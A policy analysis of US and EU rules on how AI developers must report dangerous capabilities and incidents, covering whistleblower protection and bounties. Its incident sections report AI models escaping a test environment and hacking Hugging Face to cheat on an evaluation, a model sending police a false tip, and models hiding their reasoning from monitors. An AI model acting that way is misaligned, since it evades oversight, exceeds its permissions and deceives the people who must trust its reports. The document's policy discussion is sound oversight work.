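Penalties for missing reports also encourage companies to report too much. US banks can face heavy penalties for failing to report a suspicious transaction but seldom for reporting a harmless one, and they file more than four million such reports a year. An AI developer might likewise report hundreds of trivial results along with one alarming one, either from fear of penalties or to hide the alarming one. The authority could require a senior employee to sign a short list of the most worrying results each month, so that leaving one out would be a clear breach.

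Penalties that depend on what a company knew also give it a reason to write less down, as GM's word list and Toyota's spoken instructions show. This can harm safety, because engineers learn about dangers from one another's notes. An AI researcher who is forbidden to write that a model seems over a threshold might also fail to warn the colleague who decides whether to release it. The law could require developers to keep automatic logs of their tests and a written reason for each decision about a threshold, and punish them for missing records even if nobody can prove what those records would have contained.

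## What AI laws require developers to report

Some laws already require AI developers to report, but mostly on harm that has happened. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of its wording. Under all three laws, if a test shows that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the developer doesn't have to report this as an incident.

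### What SB 53 treats as an incident

AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces the text of California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the state can fine only the large ones, so a start-up with little revenue faces no fine for failing to report.

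Most of the law concerns "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

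Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

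Only the last of these can happen before anyone suffers harm, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. This exception is there for a good reason, because developers might run fewer tests for deception if they had to file a report whenever one found it. But it also means the state may not hear promptly about some of the most informative results.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Ordinary reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which accepts them through the confidential portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and state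 whether it involved internal use of the model. A US nuclear plant operator reporting a problem would also have to explain its cause and how the operator discovered it. An AI developer that learns more after reporting may file an amended report, but doesn't have to.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual summary that the office will publish from 2027 will not name companies. These protections reduce the bad publicity a developer risks by reporting, although readers of the summary may still guess which company it describes. The office can also pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature and other government bodies.

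### How a capability finding can still come out

SB 53 has two other rules that can bring a capability finding to light, but both can take a long time.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results no later than the day it releases a new frontier model. It can leave out details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must explain the omissions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI voluntarily made its concerns about Astra public by 7 August 2026, but this requirement would have let it wait almost four weeks longer, until it released the model on 3 September. The requirement would not have applied if OpenAI had never released Astra.

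Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer that finished an assessment just after sending one summary could therefore wait three months to report it. It might also leave out a model's ability to help with weapons if it decides that this ability is dangerous only when the public can use the model.

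A developer that describes its findings must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. This rule could cover a partial report that leaves out the most worrying results. A developer can defend a mistaken statement only if the statement was both reasonable and made in good faith, so a statement based on an honest but careless reading of a test result would not qualify.

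### What happens after a report

Under SB 53, the state cannot stop a developer from training, using or releasing a model on the basis of a report. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

A finding can still lead to a restriction indirectly, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the framework promises to hold back any model above a certain threshold, releasing such a model breaks the law. This gives some legal force to if-then commitments that used to be voluntary. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expects a bad test result could raise its threshold beforehand, and one that makes only vague promises is unlikely to break them.

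The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 18 hours' revenue even for the smallest company that California can fine. In the earlier example with a one in ten chance of discovery, a $1 million fine made reporting worthwhile only if the resulting restriction cost less than about $111,000. A developer that broke several rules could receive several fines, but ten would total at most $10 million.

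The state also has few ways of finding out that a developer has withheld information. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, but it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer's records or rerun its tests.

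### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. So does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. The EU's AI Act differs much more from California's law. It sets general duties for developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies that sign it can meet them.

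| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 calculations | Same as California | Same as California | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10^25 |
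| Incidents to report | Four kinds, three of which require harm | Same as California | Same as California | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or basic rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Risk assessments for the authority | Internal-use summaries every three months | Same as California | Same as California | A report on the model, normally by its release |
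| Must a developer promptly report a bare capability finding? | No | No | No | No, but it must report crossing the computing threshold |
| Can the authority halt a model? | No | No, but developers must file a disclosure statement to operate | No | It can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

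New York's deadline is shorter than California's and better designed. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer decides that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. A developer therefore could not gain time by putting off a formal decision. General Motors reported its ignition switch defect within five working days of a committee's formal decision, but long after some staff knew the facts, and it paid a penalty for reporting late. California counts from when the developer "discovers" an incident, which leaves more room for argument. Illinois, like New York, starts the clock at reasonable belief.

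New York will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles the permit that California's regulators took away from Cruise, but a developer gets the statement by naming its owners, addresses and contacts and paying its share of the regulator's costs, without having to show that its models are safe.

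Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an annual outside audit of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Illinois and New York both set a higher penalty for repeat violations, but this adds very little to a developer's incentive to report. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, a $3 million fine makes reporting worthwhile only when the resulting restriction would cost the developer no more than about $333,000.

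The EU requires much more in a report on a serious incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what signatories of the Code must tell the authorities, including the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. Signatories must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. US nuclear operators must provide similar reports.

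The AI Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers measure computing power anyway, as they do pretraining loss, so they can't avoid this duty by skipping a test. But the amount of computing power is weak evidence of what the model can do.

The EU is the only one of the four with both a serious fine and the power to restrict models. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million. If reporting would lead to a restriction that cost the developer $2 billion, that fine would make reporting worthwhile only if the developer thought discovery was at least 77% likely. But a restriction on the EU market would probably cost less than $2 billion, because the developer could still sell the model elsewhere and train its successor.

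### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to the police but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that its models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had been testing two models internally when they left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation.

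The incident was a clear warning about the models' abilities, but California officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). It caused no known deaths or injuries, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The closest match is the rule about deceiving the developer, because the models had got past OpenAI's controls. But a model can escape without deceiving anyone, and a developer could argue that a test of hacking ability is designed to bring out this kind of behaviour. The developer is also the first to judge whether the rule applies.

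SB 53 did not require OpenAI to come forward, but its disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than it seems. Hugging Face had already made the attack public and reported it to the police, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that investigators would trace it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. Zhou found that raids on one cartel prompt confessions in other markets, and OpenAI's disclosure may have had a similar effect. Either Anthropic and Meta had known about their own incidents and kept quiet, or they found them only once they had a reason to look.

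On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger security rules throughout development. Constantin notes that no other major AI company had asked for changes to the law.

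OpenAI's amendment would have covered the Hugging Face incident. It would also have required developers to look for such incidents, which SB 53 mostly does not do. But it would not have required them to report a model that could help with a biological weapon if the model had not yet attacked anyone.

The proposal would also have benefited OpenAI commercially. The company says its new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that has already paid for a precaution often wants its competitors to pay for it too. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an executive at another company who thinks large developers can absorb such costs more easily than their competitors. OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to check the details of the proposal, but hardly a reason to reject it.

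The request came ten days before California's legislature finished for the year, leaving little time for amendments. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two AI bills that did become law, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm, even if no one had been injured. These incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request.

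### A false tip and a missing assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had sent a false tip to the police. The company took about two months to detect and report this. The tip hurt nobody and posed no catastrophic risk, so SB 53 did not require a report. Even if SB 53 had required one, the company would not have broken the 15-day deadline by failing to notice the tip, because the deadline starts at discovery. New York's reasonable-belief rule has the same gap, since a developer that isn't monitoring its model learns nothing on which to base a reasonable belief. To cover incidents that a developer hasn't noticed, the laws would need a duty to monitor, such as the one OpenAI proposed for break-ins.

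SB 53 is better suited to cases where a developer skips a risk assessment it promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done this before releasing models. If a large developer did this and the promise was in its published framework, it would have broken the law even if the models were harmless. Outsiders can sometimes spot such a breach by comparing what a company promised to publish with what it published. But only the attorney general could seek a penalty, and delaying a release to do the assessment might have cost the developer more than the $1 million penalty it risked by skipping it.

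### The federal position

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous abilities or behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September, describe a few narrower rules that might apply:

- A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.
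- Every state requires companies to tell people about certain leaks of their personal data.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, for example by hiding known weaknesses in a product it calls safe.

A developer that makes an alarming discovery in testing may not have to report it under any of these laws, because no data has leaked, no customer has lost anything, and investors may welcome the discovery.

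Several proposals would change this, but none had become law by early December 2026. One bill, which Merken and Scarcella describe as introduced but not passed, would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering a duty of care, under which developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and the commerce secretary could demand evidence that they had. A Senate draft goes further and would let the federal government block unsafe models. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

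The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a June executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. In September, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump to endorse a self-regulation plan that includes outside auditors.

A federal reporting law could replace the state rules or add to them. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. California can also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

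### How a power to block changes the incentive

A weak penalty can be enough to make developers report when a report has no consequences. Suppose that writing an incident report for California costs a developer $50,000 in staff time, and that a hidden incident has a one in ten chance of being discovered. If it is discovered, the developer must still write the report and also pay a $1 million fine. Hiding the incident then costs $105,000 on average, so reporting it is cheaper.

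Now suppose that a federal agency can block models, and that the developer expects one report in four to lead to a block costing $2 billion. Reporting then costs it $500 million on average. If it hides the finding, it faces the same risk of a block only if the finding comes out. If the chance of that is one in ten, the penalty for concealment would have to reach $4.5 billion to make reporting worthwhile. This holds even if the agency would never have blocked a model, because the developer acts on the risk it expects.

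If Congress added the power to block models to a law like SB 53, it would therefore have to change the fines too. Reports would be far more useful because officials could act on them, but developers would have much more reason not to send any.

The agency could also deter concealment by threatening to block a model for longer. If a block costs the developer $200 million a month, 22 and a half extra months would cost it the missing $4.5 billion without a fine. If the chance of discovery were 50%, two and a half extra months would be enough. Unlike a fine, this penalty doesn't require the agency to collect money from a company that may not have it. But the threat works only if the agency can find out what the developer hid and officials are willing to keep a popular product off the market for that long.

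A power to block models would also give developers another reason not to test, unless the agency could block untested models too. The proposed duty of care might help, because a developer that had run no tests would have little evidence of its precautions to show the commerce secretary. But a developer might exaggerate how careful it had been, as FirstEnergy did.

### How far the duty to report should extend

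*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, makes the most detailed case for SB 53's approach. It describes a dilemma for governments. If they regulate too early, they may lock in policies that don't work, but if they wait, people may suffer serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Because developers know the technology best, government trusts them to design and explain their own precautions, then verifies what they say.

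Ziosi and her co-writers think the law's success depends on how California carries it out, including how much detail it expects in developers' frameworks and how officials sort the incident reports they receive. They call SB 53 a critical first step but think California still needs to make sure that government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to build up its ability to evaluate models. One contributor has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives the reports, all of which have a direct interest in the law.

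The argument for collecting evidence first is reasonable, but it also counts against SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. A law meant to warn policymakers about emerging dangers will work poorly if developers can leave out most of the warning signs that precede harm. The Hugging Face incident is the kind of evidence the law was supposed to produce, and the public learned about it from the two companies involved.

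The industry objects to broader reporting duties partly because of their cost. Developers must follow several overlapping state laws, and smaller companies may struggle with compliance costs that OpenAI can afford. A vague duty to report anything alarming would also be hard to follow, and could leave officials with too many trivial reports. Each additional report gives hackers and foreign governments another chance to steal a description of a dangerous capability, and competitors might learn something from it too.

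The complaint that these laws overlap is not yet very strong, because Latham & Watkins, a law firm that advises companies on them, expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois. The objection that reporting duties are vague is stronger, since there is no settled definition of an alarming result. Theft of reported information is also a danger, though an initial report could say that a model had reached a threshold for biological weapons without describing how it did so.

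A narrow amendment could answer much of this objection. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they assess whether a model has reached them. The state could add a fifth kind of reportable incident, which would occur when a model reaches one of its developer's own thresholds or the developer can no longer rule this out. The developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours, whether or not it planned to release the model. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report Astra in early August. Officials would receive perhaps a handful of such reports a year.

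This amendment's weakness is that developers would still choose the thresholds. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could raise them or word them more vaguely, and SB 53 would allow this if the company published a justification. The state would therefore need to set some minimum thresholds itself and require a report if a developer changed a threshold while testing a model against it.

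## Whistleblower protection and bounties

An authority that cannot inspect a developer's records may still learn of a hidden finding from someone who works there. Testers, security staff and managers usually see a dangerous result before any official does. Legislators can make these people more likely to report the result, and a developer that expects a report has less reason to hide it.

### How one employee changes the calculation

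Suppose a developer has decided to hide a finding that 20 of its staff know about, and each of them has a 3% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. With n people and a chance p for each, the chance that the finding comes out is

d = 1 − (1 − p)^n

which is about 46% here. In the earlier example, where the restriction would cost the developer $2 billion, a one in ten chance of discovery called for an $18 billion penalty for concealment. At 46%, a penalty of $2.4 billion is enough.

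Colleagues don't decide independently, though, because they have signed the same agreements, own the same shares and hear the same reassurances from managers. In the table below, each person still has a 3% chance of reporting on average, but a shared pressure may silence everyone at once.

| How the 20 people behave | Chance that the finding comes out | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone, with a 3% chance of reporting | 46% | $2.4bn |
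| An even chance that all stay silent; otherwise 6% each | 35% | $3.6bn |
| A nine in ten chance that all stay silent; otherwise 30% each | 10% | $18bn |

Telling more people about a dangerous capability doesn't always make a report more likely, because each person may expect somebody else to speak. If each person's chance of reporting falls from 3% to 1% as the group grows from 20 to 60, the chance of at least one report stays at about 45%. Removing a common fear, such as losing company shares, may therefore raise that chance more than telling more people would.

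### Four measures and what they reach

Protection from retaliation helps an employee keep a job or win compensation for losing it. Freedom from secrecy agreements removes the threat of a lawsuit. A channel with technical staff lets the employee report to somebody who can judge the evidence. Payment can cover losses that the law doesn't compensate.

| Measure | Not testing | Generous reading | Silence |
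|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from retaliation | Helps if the developer skipped a test it had promised or had a duty to run | Helps a tester who disagreed with the official reading | Helps a great deal |
| Freedom from secrecy agreements | Helps former staff describe cancelled tests | Helps former staff and outside testers describe the disagreement | Helps a great deal |
| A technically able channel | Can recognise a feeble test | Matters most here, because somebody must reread the results | Useful, though documents may be proof enough |
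| Payment | Works only if the law fines developers for missing tests | Weak, because a fine is hard to win over an arguable result | Works if the fine is large |

Whistleblowers can't report the result of a test that nobody ran. An employee could reveal that managers cancelled a test, or that the company broke a promise in its published framework (breaking such a promise is illegal in California). But if the company promised nothing and nobody planned the test, the employee can report only a suspicion. Better whistleblower protection also makes findings riskier for a developer to have, so on its own it may discourage testing.

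### California's two tiers

An older California law lets any employee report breaches of the law to the authorities, and these now include breaches of SB 53. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers that break no law, but only if the person reporting is a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee may then tell the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act.

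A tester may therefore report that a model could help make a biological weapon, although the company has no duty to report this as an incident. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, objects that this makes a poorly defined group of employees, rather than the company, responsible for disclosing catastrophic risks. It also doubts that such reports would lead to much action, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and state officials still need specialists to assess the reports.

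Employees have strong remedies for retaliation, but the state's own fine is weak, at $10,000 or less. An employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

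Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and show the reports to directors every quarter. LawAI thinks companies could often work out who wrote a report, and the law doesn't forbid them to try.

Earlier drafts of the bill protected many more people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists removing contractors from the whistleblower protections among the changes made to satisfy opponents, along with cutting the maximum penalty for developers from $10 million to $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the protections were narrowed in the first days of September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, and that earlier versions had also covered board members. Excluding contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to test models and attack their safeguards.

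Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies had worried about trade secrets and about people using the protections unfairly. Those concerns would be reasonable if the law protected disclosures to the press. They are a weaker reason to exclude contractors from reporting to the attorney general, because whistleblowers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law and officials must consider trade secrets before passing them on.

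The text of California's law plainly covers a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, although the San Francisco Public Press describes the law as protecting workers only after harm has occurred. Luskin (2025) argues more convincingly, in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, that the law sets the bar for a catastrophic risk too high. A tester who sees a model give good advice on one step of making a weapon can't easily estimate whether the casualties would exceed 50. New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold and also covers contractors.

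### The federal bill and the European channel

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A company couldn't enforce a secrecy agreement against someone who had made a protected report. An employee who lost a job for reporting could get it back and receive twice the lost pay.

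The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls this the proposal's best chance of a vote. Grassley's own bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

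Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but find several gaps:

- It protects a report of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", so a company could make a cosmetic change and argue that the employee had no protection.
- It leaves out outside evaluators who test a model under an unpaid agreement with its developer.
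- It doesn't say whether "back pay" includes shares. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.
- It doesn't stop an employer from withdrawing its support for an employee's visa.

The gap over shares has already arisen in practice. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. Sayidali and colleagues propose that the law name loss of equity as a form of retaliation.

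The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel in November 2025 for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People can write anonymously and exchange messages with officials through a secure inbox. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI, though two of them advised on it. The office supervises the most capable models, so its staff are probably better able than a state attorney general's staff to judge a technical claim.

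The channel opened before the legal protection was in place. The EU's whistleblower directive was due to cover reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026. It also protects contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. An employee in San Francisco can use the channel too, but European employment law would probably offer little protection against an American employer.

### What employees disclosed in 2026

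Several people publicly resigned from AI companies in 2026. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with an open letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week over advertising in ChatGPT. Neither accused a company of hiding a dangerous capability.

A disputed dismissal shows how hard retaliation is to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's special protection for reporting dangers would probably not have covered her concerns, because they didn't involve a catastrophic risk.

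The broadest disclosure came in November, in Mills's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that internal tests had shown that the models were difficult or impossible to contain. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

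An employee's opinion that a model is too dangerous to release may well be right, but officials can't check it, and the company may have told them everything it knows. A reportable undisclosed finding is more specific. The employee identifies the model version, the test or event, the date and the result, and shows that the company withheld this information from somebody entitled to know. For example, an employee might report that on 3 October a model without safeguards completed a hard step in making a pathogen, and that the company left this out of its next summary for the state.

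One claim in the November article is closer to a finding. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it to satisfy human monitors. If a model did this outside a test designed to provoke it, the deception might be serious enough that SB 53 would require the company to report it as an incident. If the company then failed to report it, any employee could lawfully report the company. The attorney general would need dates, logs and test conditions, which a source is unlikely to give a journalist.

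Opinions are still useful to an authority. If many of a company's safety staff distrust a model, officials have a good reason to ask for its test results. However, SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, employees will matter even more as whistleblowers. Customers would have no chance to discover these models' capabilities, and SB 53 requires a company to publish a risk summary only when it releases a model.

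### Whether paying people works

Most of the evidence on paid tips comes from fraud cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been dismissed, had left under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

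Financial rewards seem to have made employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers. Health companies bill the government heavily, so their employees are often eligible. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of money. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used differences between US appeals courts, some of which had interpreted the False Claims Act more generously for whistleblowers. Stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and more of them ended in settlements, so the money did not merely attract worthless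 claims.

These results probably overstate how well a bounty would work for AI. A false invoice is fairly easy to recognise, whereas two honest experts may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bounties should work best where a company has written down its conclusion and hidden it.

### What a bounty would be a share of

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million. Pillsbury reports that the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by 2024, including $279 million to one person. SEC rules also forbid companies to impede anyone from contacting the agency. A company breaks these rules by imposing a silencing agreement, even if nobody obeys it. In 2022 the SEC fined a company $400,000 for requiring workers to notify it before they answered a government inquiry, and a penalty in 2024 reached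 $18 million. The federal AI bill has no rule against impeding reports, so an employee would still have to speak first and rely on the bill's protection afterwards.

Since July 2025, the Justice Department has offered antitrust whistleblowers 15% to 30% of criminal fines of at least $1 million. Cartel participants can qualify unless they led the cartel or coerced others. The department paid its first reward, of $1 million, in January 2026 to an individual who had exposed bid-rigging in online used-car auctions.

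Neither programme pays for AI findings as such. An employee might earn an SEC award if a developer misled investors by hiding a finding, which is more plausible now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. But even if the finding concerned public safety, the SEC would have to show that it mattered to investors.

Copying the SEC's formula into SB 53 would achieve very little. The maximum penalty of $1 million would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, and the top figure is less than seven months' median pay for an engineer at Anthropic. A single violation would also not qualify for a reward, because the SEC requires a sanction of more than $1 million.

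Suppose an employee has $2 million in equity and sees a 50% chance of losing it by reporting, and a 50% chance that the report will lead to a fine. The reward would have to be $2 million just to cover the expected loss. If the reward were 30% of the fine, the fine would have to be about $6.7 million. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, and a 10% share of that would be $60 million. However, the EU doesn't pay bounties under the AI Act.

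A legislature could instead pay a fixed sum. Britain's competition authority, for example, offers up to £250,000 for information about cartels. The reward for a verified case of concealment at an AI company might be $5 million, funded by fees on developers. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting a whistleblower's shares vest early, which would directly remove the company's hold over the employee.

Whatever its source, the reward should depend on whether the company concealed a dangerous capability, not on how dangerous the model is. Employees would then earn nothing if the company reported promptly. They might be tempted to wait until it missed its deadline before speaking up, so the authority should reduce the reward for anyone who delayed.

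In the example with 20 independent people, if payment raised each person's chance of reporting from 3% to 6%, the chance of exposure would rise from 46% to 71%. The penalty needed to deter concealment would fall from $2.4 billion to about $820 million. That is still hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in California, New York or Illinois, and more than the EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue.

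### What rewards could damage

Lawyers for companies worry that employees will go straight to the government. Oakes (2026), in *The DOJ's Whistleblower Program And Leniency*, argues that this would undermine the internal systems companies use to find and fix problems. He would reserve the largest rewards for people who report internally first and help with the company's investigation. Another Justice Department programme gives a company 120 days after an internal tip to report itself and still qualify for favourable treatment, even if the employee has already gone to the government. For a dangerous AI model, 120 days is much too long, but a few days might work. Employees who thought their managers would destroy evidence would still need to be able to report to the government immediately.

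Oakes also fears that antitrust rewards will weaken corporate leniency, since a company may lose its chance of immunity once an insider has spoken. Glad, the official in charge of US criminal antitrust enforcement, sees an advantage in this. In *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad describes a second race, "insider against company", alongside the race between companies, and warns that a firm can lose leniency while its top lawyer is scheduling the next meeting. AI has no leniency programme to weaken, and this second race would help when only one developer has a finding. That developer need not fear a rival's report, but its own employees could still report it.

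Leaks are a more serious concern, because a whistleblower's evidence might include instructions for making a weapon. But the initial report rarely needs to include those instructions. An employee can say which test the model passed and where the company keeps the transcripts, and officials with secure systems can collect the rest. A trusted official channel may even prevent leaks, since people without one are more likely to approach the press.

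False alarms would waste officials' time and could harm a company if news of an investigation got out. Bounties somewhat limit the temptation to file false reports, because they pay only after the authority has proved its case. Honest mistakes are more likely than deliberate false reports, especially from employees who have seen only part of the evidence. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit run by one of Gitau's co-writers, lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This could filter out some mistaken reports before they reach an official.

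A developer might also respond by telling fewer people about a finding. If it told five employees instead of 20, each with an independent 3% chance of reporting, the chance of exposure would fall from 46% to 14%, and the penalty needed would rise from $2.4 billion to about $12 billion. It might also avoid writing the result down, which would leave a whistleblower with little proof. LawAI points to a modest incentive in the other direction. Under SB 53, a company that has reported an incident has reason to tell its staff, so that they don't report the company for failing to disclose it. A stronger rule would require developers to send every dangerous-capability result to a fixed list of safety staff and at least one director, and to log who opened it.

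## Testing by outsiders

If the law requires outsiders to test every frontier model, the developer no longer decides whether anyone looks for dangerous capabilities. By contrast, whistleblowers can reveal only what somebody inside the company already knows, and leniency and penalties for concealment work only if the developer has looked.

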